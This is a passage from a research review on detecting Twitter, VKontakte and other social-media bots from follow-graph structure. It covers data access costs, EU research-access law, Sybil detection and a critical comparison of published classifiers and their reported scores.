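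Sampling has much less effect on extreme duplication. If all 400 lists were identical, duplication would be 0.9975, and a sample of 100 would still give 0.99. A sample can therefore be good enough to find accounts whose neighbours have nearly identical lists, as the purchased followers in Shah and colleagues' study did, but it is a poor way to measure the moderate overlap that might distinguish an ordinary person from a bot that follows accounts at random.

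A fixed cap on the sample causes a more serious problem because it affects some accounts more than others. In the baseline dataset of Cresci and colleagues, the average fake account had about 18 followers and the average human about 916. A cap of 250 would include every follower of the average fake account but only 27 per cent of the average human's. Any difference in density or duplication between the two groups would then partly reflect follower count, which is already in the profile.

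One solution is to measure the average overlap between pairs of lists. In the example, two lists have 1.25 names in common on average, whether they come from the full 400 or the sample of 100. The expected value is the same for any random sample of at least two lists, although small samples give noisier estimates. The share of the ego's neighbours who follow each other also stays the same on average if the program chooses neighbours at random and fetches their lists in full. Total size, duplication and density change with the number of lists sampled, so researchers who use them should sample the same number from every ego.

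### X's prices in 2026

After X ended free access, follower lists became hard for most researchers to get, even if they could pay. X's *Changelog* records that the company removed requests for these lists from its Basic and Pro plans on 26 June 2023. That left the Enterprise plan, which has historically started at around $42,000 a month, according to TweetScout's *X (Twitter) API Rate Limits in 2026* (2026). Researchers in this period therefore had strong reasons to rely on graphs that others had collected earlier.

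X has since introduced a pay-per-use system in which developers buy credit and pay for each item they read. The pilot began in October 2025 and the public launch followed on 6 February 2026, according to *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of X's changelog. Developers can again get follower lists without an Enterprise contract, and X offers lists of both followers and followed accounts for any user. Commercial users still need the Enterprise plan (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). According to its terms, the pay-per-use system is intended for hobbyists, prototypes and applications with few users, among others.

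As of July 2026, X charged these prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One account in a follower or followed list | $0.010 |
| One profile | $0.010 |
| One post | $0.005 |

The vendor Xpoz (2026) checked X's documentation on 4 October and found the prices for reading data unchanged. Developers pay only a tenth of a cent per item for data from their own accounts, but that discount doesn't help anyone classifying other people's accounts.

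Under the old limits, a list of 4,000 names took one request and cost no more than a list of 40. It now costs a hundred times as much. Consider again an ego that follows 400 accounts. The price of its two-step graph depends almost entirely on how many accounts those 400 follow:

| Average length of the 400 lists | One ego | 2,000 egos |
|---|---|---|
| 39 (the median active user in 2012) | $160 | $320,000 |
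| 500 | $2,004 | $4.0 million |
| 1,000 | $4,004 | $8.0 million |

The profiles of all 2,000 egos would cost $20.

These amounts assume that X charges for every entry. It may charge less, because it normally doesn't bill a developer twice for the same item within one UTC day. X gives users and posts as examples of items but doesn't explain how the rule applies to an account that appears in several follower lists. If the item is the listed account, a program would pay for each distinct account only once a day, and duplication of 0.5 would halve the price of the second step. If the item is the follow link, every entry would count separately and there would be no saving. X also calls the rule a "soft guarantee", so a research budget should probably allow for the full price.

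Collecting a realistic graph is expensive even at the lower estimate of a cent for each distinct account. Myers and colleagues found that the typical graph around a user who followed 100 others contained 367,000 accounts, which would cost $3,670 to collect. Barack Obama's list from 2012 alone would cost over $6,000 at this price. Leaving out such long lists saves money, but researchers should apply the same cutoff to bots and humans.

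Researchers can work out the price in advance. Twitter's old requests that returned 5,000 accounts at a time gave only their identifiers. X's *Get Users Followers* documents a newer request that returns at most 1,000 accounts but can include their profiles, with the date each account joined and how many accounts it follows. If the request for followed accounts works the same way, researchers can use the ego's own list to calculate L, the total number of second-step entries, before paying for any of them. For an ego that follows 400 accounts, that list costs $4. It would also supply three of the four Class C features that Cresci and colleagues used, all except the bidirectional link ratio. The two-step graph would be worth $2,000 only if it improved on a classifier that already had the $4 list.

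Speed has become less of a constraint. X's comparison online in November 2024 still listed a default of 15 requests per 15 minutes for follower and followed lists. TweetScout's guide of March 2026, which promotes a competing data service, gives 300 requests per 15 minutes and attributes the figure to X's documentation. At that rate, the 401 requests for one ego take about 20 minutes and 2,000 egos take 28 days, if no list exceeds 1,000 names. If the limit is still 15, the collection still takes 557 days. According to X's *Rate limits* for the current API, these limits are separate from billing, so collecting more slowly does not reduce the bill.

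One-step lists used to be far slower to collect than timelines, but at the 2026 prices, the lists for one group of human accounts would cost only about three times as much as the timelines. For this group, Cresci and colleagues collected the data of 574 followers of a Twitter account they had set up for the project, including 616,193 posts and 971,649 linked accounts. Without any discount for repeats, the profiles would cost about $6, the posts $3,081 and the linked accounts $9,716.

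Beskow and Carley's second shortcut, collecting a neighbour's latest 200 posts instead of its list of accounts, also works less well now. Two hundred posts cost $1, the same as a list of 100 accounts, so the shortcut saves money only if the list has more than 100 names. For an ego with 250 sampled followers, the 50,000 posts would cost $250. According to Xpoz, pay-per-use customers are also limited to 3 million posts a month, enough for 60 such egos. A set of 250 would therefore take more than four months, compared with the 20 hours that Beskow and Carley needed.

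Sampling lists remains the most direct way to save money. Buying an ego's full list of 400 accounts, but the lists of only 20 of those accounts, at an average of 500 names each, reduces the price from $2,004 to $104 per ego. A dataset of 2,000 egos would still cost $208,000. A smaller dataset would be more realistic for most university groups, but it would make small improvements in accuracy harder to detect.

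Other companies sell X data too. TweetScout promotes a service that, by the seller's own figures, allows 20 requests a second, each returning up to 200 followers, with plans from $49 a month. Before using such a service to study network structure, researchers should check that its follower lists are complete, because missing names would affect duplication and density much as sampling does.

### Access under European law

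In the European Union, Article 40 of the 2022 Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from X. The article applies to very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and provides two routes to the data.

Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can see on the platform's website or app. Follower lists that X displays to its users should count as public data. The platform must give access without undue delay to researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. They may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections. Studies of bots have a good claim to qualify, because the law requires platforms to consider "automated exploitation" of their services when assessing these risks.

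Paragraph 4 extends to data that the public cannot see. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which can vet them and order the platform to provide the data. The detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. This route could in principle supply follower-graph data that the API never has, such as all the links among the outermost accounts, or follow links that no longer exist.

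Researchers who have a right to the data may not get it promptly. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act, partly because the company had obstructed researchers' access to public data. A research group could reasonably apply under Article 40, but planning a study that depends on X's cooperation would be risky. Researchers who study bots with no link to a systemic risk, such as some commercial spammers, may not qualify.

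### Open networks

Some newer platforms publish their follow graphs. Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open system that stores each account's posts and follows in a public repository that anyone can download. The repository lists the accounts its owner follows but not the owner's followers. A program can therefore build a two-step graph of followed accounts by downloading 401 repositories, one for the ego and one for each of its 400 neighbours, with no charge per name. To find an account's followers, the program needs an index of everyone else's repositories, which Bluesky provides through its public API.

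Mastodon is less convenient because it consists of thousands of independently run servers. Users can follow accounts on other servers, but each server has complete follower lists only for its own accounts, so a program that builds a two-step graph may have to contact dozens of servers. Users can also hide their lists from the public, and the accounts with missing lists are unlikely to be a random sample.

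Unlike X, Mastodon and Bluesky do not charge per item. Czuryszkiewicz (2026) compares platforms in *Social Media API Rate Limits* and notes that Mastodon limits requests per period, while Bluesky uses a points system for actions such as posting. Collecting the two-step graphs of 2,000 egos with lists of 500 names would cost $4 million at X's prices, whereas on Bluesky the main costs would be bandwidth, storage and programming time.

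Cheap access makes these networks good places to test whether duplication and other two-step measures separate bots from humans. But researchers would first need reliably labelled accounts there, and most labelled bots come from Twitter. A positive result on Bluesky also might not apply to X, where the users, following habits and market for fake followers are different.

X doesn't need to make API requests or buy follower lists because it stores every follow link on its own servers, which is how Myers and colleagues could analyse Twitter's complete graph. The company would still have to pay for the computing, but a small improvement in detection could justify using the two-step graph inside X even if outside researchers could never afford it.

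## Classifying accounts from graph structure alone

If the follow graph alone contains a signal, a program should be able to tell bots from people without using their profiles or posts. Several groups have tried this, with scores ranging from little better than guessing to almost perfect. These scores need careful reading because the classifiers often also had outside information from followed counts, account numbers or the labels of other accounts.

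### Clustering two-step graphs on Twitter

Cornelissen and colleagues made the most direct test of the two-step graph. They took the 2,573 accounts that Varol and colleagues had labelled, found 2,178 still active, and collected a two-step graph of followed accounts around each of those. They computed 13 measures: size, density, reciprocity, assortativity, articulation points, and local and global clustering; centralisation by in-degree, out-degree and total degree; and the same three degrees for a single account, presumably the ego. They then repeated the calculation on a one-step graph, which they made by removing poorly connected accounts from the larger one.

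They trained no classifier. Instead they used clustering, which sorts accounts into groups by similarity and never sees a label. Two accounts counted as similar if their 13 measures were correlated, either by value (Pearson) or by rank (Spearman). Three algorithms then divided the accounts into two clusters:

- PAM picks two representative accounts and puts every other account with the one it resembles more.
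- FANNY gives each account a degree of membership in each cluster.
- AGNES starts with every account on its own and keeps merging the most similar groups.

Combining two correlations, three algorithms and two graphs gives twelve variants. PAM and FANNY gave the same results with either correlation, so the table has only eight rows. The true positive rate and phi are other names for recall and the MCC, respectively. The false positive rate is the share of humans wrongly flagged.

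| Algorithm and correlation | Graph | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNES, Spearman | Two-step | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| AGNES, Spearman | One-step | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| AGNES, Pearson | Two-step | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| AGNES, Pearson | One-step | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 | −0.03 |
| FANNY, either | Two-step | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
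| FANNY, either | One-step | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| PAM, either | Two-step | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| PAM, either | One-step | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

The main result was an accuracy of 70 per cent, which is barely better than always guessing "human". The paper reports 1,462 humans and 671 bots, which is 45 short of the 2,178 active accounts but consistent with the reported precision. Guessing "human" for all of these would score 68.5 per cent. The best clustering classified only about 30 more of the 2,133 accounts correctly, and ten of the twelve variants did worse than labelling every account human.

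The true and false positive rates are better evidence. The best variant flagged 85 per cent of the bots and 37 per cent of the humans, whereas a method that learned nothing from the graph would flag about the same share of each. On a set with equal numbers of bots and humans, those rates would give an accuracy of 0.74, against 0.50 for guessing. The signal is real, but it would be hard to use in practice because precision was only 0.51, meaning that almost half of the roughly 1,100 flagged accounts belonged to people.

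Clustering doesn't reveal which cluster contains the bots. Cornelissen and colleagues used the labels to decide, and had to reverse their first assumption in four variants. Using the labels this way raised the scores very little, since it settled a single yes-or-no choice for the whole set, which a user could make with a handful of known accounts. Choosing the best of twelve variants by their scores is more likely to make the method look better than it is. But every two-step variant had a phi of at least 0.32, so the signal doesn't depend on that choice.

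The two-step graph had higher accuracy and a higher phi than the one-step graph in all six comparisons, although Cornelissen and colleagues had expected the smaller graph to work better because it contained less noise. This result shows that two-step data can separate bots from humans to some extent, but it does not show that the links at the second step are responsible. Some of the measures, such as size and out-degree, largely reflect followed counts, which are available from profiles. The researchers did not report which measures separated the clusters or how well followed counts would have done alone, and their measures did not include duplication.

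### Friend graphs on VKontakte

Kolomeets, Chechulin and Kotenko (2021), in *Bot detection by friends graph in social networks*, reported much higher scores on VKontakte, a Russian network similar to Facebook, where friendship is mutual. They created groups with absurd content, which real users would be unlikely to join, and bought likes for them from three companies. They labelled the 2,461 accounts that supplied the likes as bots, and took 3,031 human accounts from ten ordinary groups on subjects such as cycling, hockey and software development.

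For each account, the researchers fetched its friend list and the friend list of every friend. They kept only the friends and the links among them, which gives a one-step graph without the account itself (the ego).

Kolomeets and colleagues computed 78 features. Most came from calculating a value for every account in the graph, such as its number of links, and then taking the mean, quartiles and standard deviation. Others described the sizes of communities within the graph, or were familiar measures such as clustering and assortativity. But six features did not measure the graph's shape: the ego's account number and five statistics of its friends' account numbers. VKontakte has numbered accounts roughly in order of registration, so these six features indicate how old the ego and its friends' accounts are. The researchers published no score without them, so we can't tell how much of the result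 came from structure and how much from account age.

They trained a random forest and a small neural network. In the main test, with all kinds of bot in both the training and test data, the neural network had an AUC of 0.938. To imitate the arrival of new bots, they also left out bots of one quality (as described by the sellers) or from one company at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on those left out.

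| Bots in the test data | Bots in the training data | AUC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | All kinds | 0.938 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Low quality | Medium and high | 0.933 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Medium quality | Low and high | 0.954 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| High quality | Low and medium | 0.835 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Company A | B and C | 0.971 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Company B | A and C | 0.817 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
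| Company C | A and B | 0.636 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

A platform that had trained on companies A and B would have missed nearly half of company C's bots and flagged 16 per cent of its human users. Kolomeets and colleagues conclude that the method is fairly robust to companies with new ways of managing bots because the average AUC across the three companies is about 0.8, but that average is misleading given the result for company C.

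The random forest's AUC was lower in the main test, at 0.886, but the two figures are not comparable. All the random forest's AUCs equal the average of its recall and the share of humans it classified correctly, because they were calculated from yes/no answers instead of scores. This method usually understates a classifier's performance.

Many of these "bots" may also be people. Company A is an exchange where real users perform tasks for money, and the researchers think people probably controlled the other two companies' high-quality accounts. High-quality accounts make up 1,261 of the 2,461. The classifier may have learned to recognise accounts whose owners sell likes, which is useful to a platform but is not the same as detecting automation. The humans in the study all came from ten groups, and members of those groups were in both the training and the test data, so the study doesn't show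 how often the classifier would flag other kinds of people.

Karpov and Glazkova (2020), in *Detecting Automatically Managed Accounts in Online Social Networks*, also studied VKontakte, but used an algorithm called node2vec to find the features. Node2vec takes random walks from friend to friend and gives each account a list of numbers, called an embedding. Accounts that appear on the same walks get similar numbers.

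Researchers studying VKontakte separated technical accounts, which are mostly created and controlled by software, from sophisticated accounts, which people run partly by hand or have hijacked for fraud. They identified some through shops that sell accounts and others by checking which users VKontakte later blocked. Using only the friend graph, they reached an AUC of 0.931 for technical accounts and 0.823 for sophisticated ones. Their baseline, which used only profile features, reached 0.785, but they didn't report separate baseline results for the two kinds of account.

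The AUC of 0.931 is probably too optimistic, because it was the best result from 25 combinations of two settings that control how the walks move. Changing one setting from 0.5 to 1 reduced the AUC to 0.776. The final graph contained only 270 technical and 159 sophisticated accounts, so a difference between two combinations could easily be due to chance.

How Karpov and Glazkova collected the graph could also have affected the result. They built it outwards from the bots because the complete network of friends of friends would have held about 12 million accounts, too many for their random walks. As they acknowledge, accounts at the edge lost their links to accounts outside the graph, which distorts measures of their centrality. Bots were therefore more likely than humans to have complete neighbourhoods. Embeddings also reflect where an account sits in a particular graph, not just the shape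 of its surroundings, so the classifier may have learned which parts of this graph contained bots, which would not help it classify accounts in another graph.

### A limit on strong ties

In *Making social networks more human*, Berry, Phillips and Saia used no labelled accounts to train their method. They started from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's argument that people's limited time and attention restrict how many close relationships they can keep up. By this argument, an account with too many close ties is unlikely to be one person acting alone.

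They estimate closeness from the graph. If accounts u and v follow each other, have dᵤ and dᵥ mutual links, and share t mutual contacts, the strength of their tie is:

strength = 2t / (dᵤ + dᵥ − 2)

The strength is 0 if the two accounts share no contacts and 1 if they share all of them. An earlier presentation, *Making Social-Network Data Sets More Human to Aid National-Security Graph Analytics* (2018), describes a rule based on this measure. For each account, the method finds the largest number s such that at least a share s of the account's ties have a strength of s or more. An account with d mutual links then has a total strength of at least s²d, and the method flags it if s²d exceeds a limit, D. The researchers set D three standard deviations above the network's average. For a Twitter graph from 2010, D was 50, so an account with 200 mutual links would exceed the limit if s was above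 0.5. If its contacts also had 200 mutual links each, the account would have to share about 100 contacts with each of more than half of them.

The method flagged 0.04 per cent of the accounts in the 2010 graph, or about 17,000 out of 41.5 million. More than 80 per cent of the flagged accounts had Botometer scores of 0.5 or higher. This agreement is useful evidence because Botometer didn't use follower lists, so the two methods relied on largely different data. But Botometer makes mistakes, and a score of 0.5 doesn't prove that an account is automated.

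Used as a general detector, the method would miss nearly all bots. Because s cannot be greater than 1, no account with 50 or fewer mutual links can exceed the limit, however tightly connected it is, and the typical purchased follower has far fewer than 50. The largest group of unflagged accounts that all followed each other was a small network of weather bots.

Some flagged accounts belonged to real people and businesses. Berry and colleagues found a musician from a late-night show closely linked to a frisbee golf company and an unrelated Canadian firm. They suspect that all three had paid the same company to manage their accounts, and that it had connected its customers to each other. If so, the method correctly detected artificial links, but calling the accounts "bots" would be misleading.

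### Spreading trust from known accounts

In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false accounts, known as Sybils. A Sybil detector starts from accounts already known to be honest and measures how well the rest of the network is connected to them, whereas Cornelissen and colleagues measure the network around one account to judge whether it looks human.

*A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015) lists three assumptions behind SybilGuard and SybilRank, two well-known detectors. The first is that few links, called attack edges, connect fake accounts to honest ones. The second is that the honest part of the network is fast-mixing, which means that a random walk's position soon becomes nearly independent of where it started. The third is that at least one honest account is already known.

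SybilGuard (2006) traces one random path through the network from a trusted account and another from a suspect account, and accepts the suspect if the paths cross. Paths from honest accounts tend to stay in the honest part of the network and meet there, but a path from a fake account must first cross one of the few links between fake and honest accounts.

SybilRank, from 2012, gives known honest accounts some trust and lets it spread. At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its neighbours. An account's new trust is the sum of what its neighbours pass on:

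new trust of u = sum over neighbours v of (trust of v / number of links of v)

Suppose A, B, C and D are honest and all friends with each other. X, Y and Z are Sybils and also friends with each other. D has accepted a friend request from X, so D–X is the only attack edge. A is known to be honest and starts with one unit of trust. After two steps, the trust has spread like this:

| Account | Links | Trust | Trust per link |
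|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.306 | 0.102 |
| B and C | 3 each | 0.194 each | 0.065 |
| D | 4 | 0.222 | 0.056 |
| X | 3 | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| Y and Z | 2 each | 0 | 0 |

SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of links because popular accounts would otherwise rank higher simply by collecting trust from more neighbours. It then ranks the accounts, and the three Sybils in the example come last. SybilRank must stop spreading trust early, because otherwise every account in the example would end up with 0.05 per link and they would all tie.

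The example also shows that an attacker can defeat the method by getting honest users to accept Sybils as friends, because each new friendship opens another path for trust. On Twitter, a detector would have to ignore a Sybil's one-way links to honest accounts and use only mutual links or links from honest accounts to the Sybil. Even that may not be enough, because some people follow back anyone who follows them, and Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan cite a study of the Chinese network Renren in which fake accounts were mixed in with real communities.

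Fast mixing is also doubtful. According to *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017), a survey of measurements across social networks, random walks from some accounts take much longer to spread out than walks from others. Mixing is much faster if researchers delete the accounts with the fewest links, as they did when evaluating SybilGuard. But a platform can't delete its new and quiet users, and many bots also have few links.

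*The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) describes an experiment that compared SybilGuard with three other detectors of fake accounts, or Sybils. In the experiment, all four in effect ranked accounts by how well they were connected to a trusted account, and ordinary algorithms for finding communities could replace them. Because the detectors were sensitive to communities, they could misclassify a group of real people with few outside friends as Sybils. Adding trusted accounts in many communities would help, but somebody has to verify those accounts.

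Later methods use known fakes too. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe SybilWalk, which connects every known fake to one extra point in the graph and every known honest account to another. It scores each account by the probability that a random walk from it reaches the "fake" point first, and classifies accounts scoring above 0.5 as fake. SybilSCAR combines random walks with methods that repeatedly update each account's probability of being fake using its neighbours' probabilities.

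Sybil detection and ego-graph measures have different weaknesses. An operator could defeat ego-graph measures by giving a bot a realistic set of neighbours, but those neighbours might still be poorly connected to trusted accounts. A popular bot with many human followers may receive a lot of trust even if the graph around it looks strange. Researchers can measure one account's graph with a few hundred lists, but Sybil detectors need a large connected part of the network, which is much easier for the platform to obtain.

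### Patterns of three accounts

Ran, Xiao and Xu (2025) combined local structure with known labels in *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model*. They used 30 motifs, which are patterns of links among three accounts, distinguished by the directions of the links and the ego's position. In six, the ego is in the middle with a neighbour on each side. In 15, every pair of accounts is linked. In the other nine, the ego is at one end of a chain, so the motif includes an account two links away.

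Ran and colleagues did not simply count the patterns. Suppose an ego forms a pattern with accounts B and C. They count the bots, b, and the humans, h, that form the same pattern with B and C, and give the pair a score of:

log(a × (b + 1) / (h + 1))

Here a is the number of humans in the network divided by the number of bots. If a is 1 and four bots but no humans share the pattern, the pair scores log 5, or about 1.6. If four humans and no bots share it, the score is −1.6. The ego's value for a pattern is the sum of the scores of all its pairs. An ego is therefore suspicious if it has the same neighbours as known bots, even if the shape of its graph is ordinary.

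A second version also divides the patterns by whether the neighbours are bots or humans, which produces 114 patterns. The researchers trained a classifier on each version, using only the follow links in four public Twitter datasets, and compared the classifiers with Botometer and other detectors. The table gives the AUCs.

| Dataset | 30 patterns | 114 patterns | SybilWalk | SybilSCAR | Botometer |
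|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 0.972 | 0.992 | 0.500 | 0.892 | 0.823 |
| MGTAB | 0.851 | 0.907 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.810 |
| TwiBot-20 | 0.787 | 0.914 | 0.558 | 0.420 | 0.810 |
| TwiBot-22 | 0.908 | 0.942 | 0.673 | 0.639 | 0.810 |

The 114 patterns had the highest AUC on all four datasets, but using them to check a new account requires knowing which of its neighbours are bots. On TwiBot-20, AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.787 without the neighbours' labels, slightly below Botometer. Even the 30 simpler patterns depend on labels for other accounts with the same neighbours. The paper describes ten-fold cross-validation but no step that hides the test accounts' labels while counting patterns. If the researchers included those labels, the scores are too high.

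SybilWalk and SybilSCAR did poorly on most of these datasets. On Cresci-15 and MGTAB, SybilWalk classified almost every account as a bot. The bots may have had too many human contacts for the method to separate them from humans. The datasets may also lack too many of the links it needs to spread trust. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan point out that labelled accounts in such datasets are often far apart in the network, with many of the links between them missing.

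Ran and colleagues conclude that patterns reaching the second step tend to work better than others, but their results for individual patterns are mixed. On Cresci-15, one second-step pattern had an accuracy of 0.941, matching all 30 patterns combined, while the best pattern of any other type reached 0.721. On TwiBot-20, the best second-step pattern led only narrowly, by 0.655 to 0.650. On MGTAB and TwiBot-22, patterns using only the ego's immediate neighbours did best, at 0.732 and 0.765. These results support the second step less strongly than those of Cornelissen and colleagues, although a single pattern is a much narrower measure than a whole two-step graph.

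*LGB* (2024) also relates the number of separate pieces in an account's ego network to whether the account is labelled a bot. It examines networks of human neighbours and bot neighbours separately and associates fewer pieces with bots. It suggests that a cohesive network helps bots spread misinformation and work together, though a simple bot might be expected to have a loose, random network.

### Why the scores differ

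Part of the gap between 0.70 on Twitter and 0.938 on VKontakte comes from comparing accuracy with AUC. The average of the true positive rate and the share of humans classified correctly gives a fairer comparison. On this measure, the best clustering by Cornelissen and colleagues scores 0.74, and the neural network of Kolomeets and colleagues scores 0.88.

Training probably explains some of the remaining difference. Clustering splits accounts along their largest differences, which might simply be whether they follow thousands of accounts or dozens. A supervised classifier can instead use the differences that match the labels. Training a random forest on the 13 Twitter measures would show how much this matters, but Cornelissen and colleagues did not try it.

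Mutual friendship may also help classification, because a bot on VKontakte needs other users to accept it, whereas a bot on Twitter can copy the list of accounts a real person follows.

Performance also depends on the type of bot. Accounts from the same seller are likely to have similar networks because the same people or software built them. The bots that Varol and colleagues labelled had no common seller, and the annotators often disagreed about them, so some apparent classification errors may be labelling errors. The VKontakte results for company C show how much performance can drop when the seller changes, even on the same platform with the same features.

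Results can differ as much between datasets from one platform as they do between the two platforms. With the 30 patterns and the same classifier, Ran and colleagues obtained AUCs from 0.787 to 0.972 on different Twitter datasets. None of these studies ran one method on both Twitter and VKontakte, so the advantage of mutual friendship is plausible but untested.

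## Adding network features to profile and content features

In three studies of Twitter, adding data about an account's neighbours improved a classifier's accuracy in cross-validation. None of the studies added only follow data to a full set of profile and content features, so none measured exactly what the follow graph adds to those features.

### Features designed to be hard to fake

Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2013), in *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*, rebuilt four earlier detectors and examined the spammers they missed. These spammers had more followers and more tweets than spammers in general. Websites sold followers for half a cent to five cents each. Some spammers also diluted their spam with famous quotations, or used software to reword one message many times. An early version of the study, *Die Free or Live Hard?*, appeared in 2011, so these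 tactics were already in use by then.

Six of the ten new features describe the account's neighbours, on the theory that a spammer can change its own behaviour but not its neighbours'.

| Feature | Definition | Expected value for spammers | Difficulty of faking, as rated by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local clustering coefficient | Share of the possible links among the account's followers that exist | Low | High |
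| Betweenness centrality | How often the account lies on the shortest path between two others | High | High |
| Bidirectional link ratio | Share of followed accounts that follow back | Low | Medium |
| Average neighbours' followers | Mean follower count of the followed accounts | Low | Low |
| Average neighbours' tweets | Mean tweet count of the followed accounts | Low | Low |
| Followed accounts to median neighbours' followers | Number of followed accounts / their median follower count | High | High |

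The other four features don't need network data. Three describe posts sent through the API by unregistered programs: their share of all posts, how many contain links, and how similar they are. The fourth is the number of followed accounts divided by the account's age.

Yang, Harkreader and Gu define a feature's robustness as the cost of evading it minus the profit the spammer still makes. Suppose a spammer follows 1,000 accounts with 200 followers each. If it replaces ten of them with celebrities with a million followers each, the mean follower count of the accounts it follows rises from 200 to about 10,200, but the median stays at 200. To raise the median, about half the list would have to be popular accounts, which leaves less room for potential victims.

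This reasoning applies to spammers who need victims. A fake follower doesn't need any, so its operator could easily fill the list of accounts it follows with popular ones. The researchers also concede that a careful spammer could choose whom to follow so that its clustering and betweenness look normal. Their ratings are judgements based on the formula, since they did not measure what evading the features would require or test whether anyone could do it. They also gave their highest rating to account age, which is already in the profile data.

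The argument for betweenness has a further problem. For an account v in a graph of n accounts, the measure is:

betweenness of v = 1 / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) × sum over pairs s, t of (shortest paths from s to t through v / all shortest paths from s to t)

Yang, Harkreader and Gu use betweenness centrality because they expect a spammer that follows unrelated people to create new short paths between them. But they define it on a directed graph, where a path can reach the spammer only through one of its followers. A spammer with no followers therefore has a betweenness of 0, no matter how many strangers it follows.

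### Testing the new features on spammers

The researchers collected 485,721 accounts and looked for spammers by checking the links in their posts. They used Google's list of dangerous sites and a virtual machine that opened each page and checked for tampering. They kept accounts with malicious links in more than 10 per cent of their collected posts, then removed doubtful cases by hand. This left 2,060 spammers, which they compared with 20,000 accounts that had posted no malicious links. They did not label accounts as automated or human, so the results apply to automation only to the extent that spammers use it.

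They trained four algorithms on eight features from earlier work, including account age, the number of accounts followed, the ratio of accounts followed to followers, and the share of posts with links. They then added the ten new features and retrained the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Recall, 8 old features | Recall, all 18 | False positive rate, 8 old features | False positive rate, all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
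| Random forest | 0.737 | 0.848 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Decision tree | 0.697 | 0.840 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Bayesian network | 0.762 | 0.838 | 0.068 | 0.010 |
| Decorate (a combination of decision trees) | 0.697 | 0.854 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

With the new features, the random forest found about 1,747 of the 2,060 spammers instead of 1,518, and wrongly flagged about 80 of the other 20,000 accounts instead of 260. The full feature set also did better than the four earlier detectors, the best of which used 62 features and found 78 per cent of the spammers.

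The features about API posts may account for much of that large improvement. The researchers ranked all 18 features by information gain, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about an account's class. The share of posts sent through the API tied for first with account age and the ratio of followed accounts to followers, which are both profile features. Betweenness came third, the bidirectional link ratio sixth and clustering seventh. The median-based feature, one of those rated hardest to fake, came seventeenth.

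These ranks don't reliably show what each feature adds. Betweenness fell to seventeenth when the researchers ranked the features by AUC instead, and a high-ranking feature may only repeat information in another. A classifier using the eight old features and the six network features would have shown this directly, but Yang, Harkreader and Gu did not report one.

The researchers also ran the full classifier on 3,500 new accounts without labels, and it flagged 70. On inspection, 37 had posted spam and 25 looked like suspicious advertisers. They counted both groups as correct, for a precision of 89 per cent. If only the accounts that posted spam count, precision is 53 per cent. They did not test the old features alone on these accounts, so the result doesn't show whether the new features helped.

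### Why the best single feature adds so little

Cresci and colleagues tested most of these features, though not clustering or betweenness, on their 1,950 humans and 1,950 purchased fake followers. The two groups are equal in size, so the initial uncertainty about an account's class is 1 bit, and a feature that separated the groups perfectly would have an information gain of 1 bit.

| Feature | Data needed | Information gain |
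|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional link ratio | Both of the account's lists | 0.905 |
| Followed accounts / followers² | Profile | 0.733 |
| Number of tweets | Profile | 0.621 |
| Account age | Profile | 0.539 |
| Followed accounts / their median follower count | One list and the profiles on it | 0.336 |
| Average follower count of followed accounts | One list and the profiles on it | 0.327 |
| Average tweet count of followed accounts | One list and the profiles on it | 0.203 |

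The link ratio worked much better here than it did for the spammers studied by Yang, Harkreader and Gu. About 70 per cent of those spammers had ratios below 0.2, but so did about half of all the accounts collected for that study.

To find out how much a classifier depended on the link ratio, Cresci and colleagues removed it from the nine features they had taken from that earlier study and trained a decision tree on the other eight. The tree grew from 33 nodes to 101, and its errors rose from about 39 of the 3,900 accounts to about 156. They also trained trees on profile features alone and on every feature they had:

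| Features | Nodes in the tree | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine features, with the link ratio | 33 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| The same set without the link ratio | 101 | 0.960 | 0.917 |
| Profile features only | 31 | 0.983 | 0.962 |
| All features | 31 | 0.992 | 0.983 |

Removing the link ratio from the nine-feature set quadrupled the errors because that set had no follower count. Without the ratio, its tree had to rely on account age, posting habits and the neighbours' popularity. The profile tree never had the link ratio, but it did have follower counts. It made fewer than half as many errors without using any posts or lists, and was almost as good as the tree with all the features.

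A follower count can replace much of the link ratio because an account can't have more mutual links than followers. The link ratio therefore has an upper limit:

bidirectional link ratio ≤ followers / followed accounts

An account with the fake followers' average counts follows 451 accounts and has 18 followers, so the share of followed accounts that follow it back can't exceed 0.04. The human averages, 466 followed accounts and 916 followers, don't limit this ratio. The two counts are therefore enough to show that the fake account's ratio is close to 0, and the lists of followers and followed accounts would only add the exact value. The profile feature that divides followed accounts by the square of followers separates the two accounts even more widely, at about 1.4 for the fake and 0.0006 for the human.

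Information gain measures the overlap. The profile feature removes 0.733 of the 1 bit of uncertainty, which leaves 0.267. The link ratio removes 0.905 bits on its own, but it can remove at most 0.267 once the classifier has the profile feature. At least 0.638 bits of its information gain therefore repeat what the profile feature provides. The link ratio can add even less once the classifier also has the other profile features.

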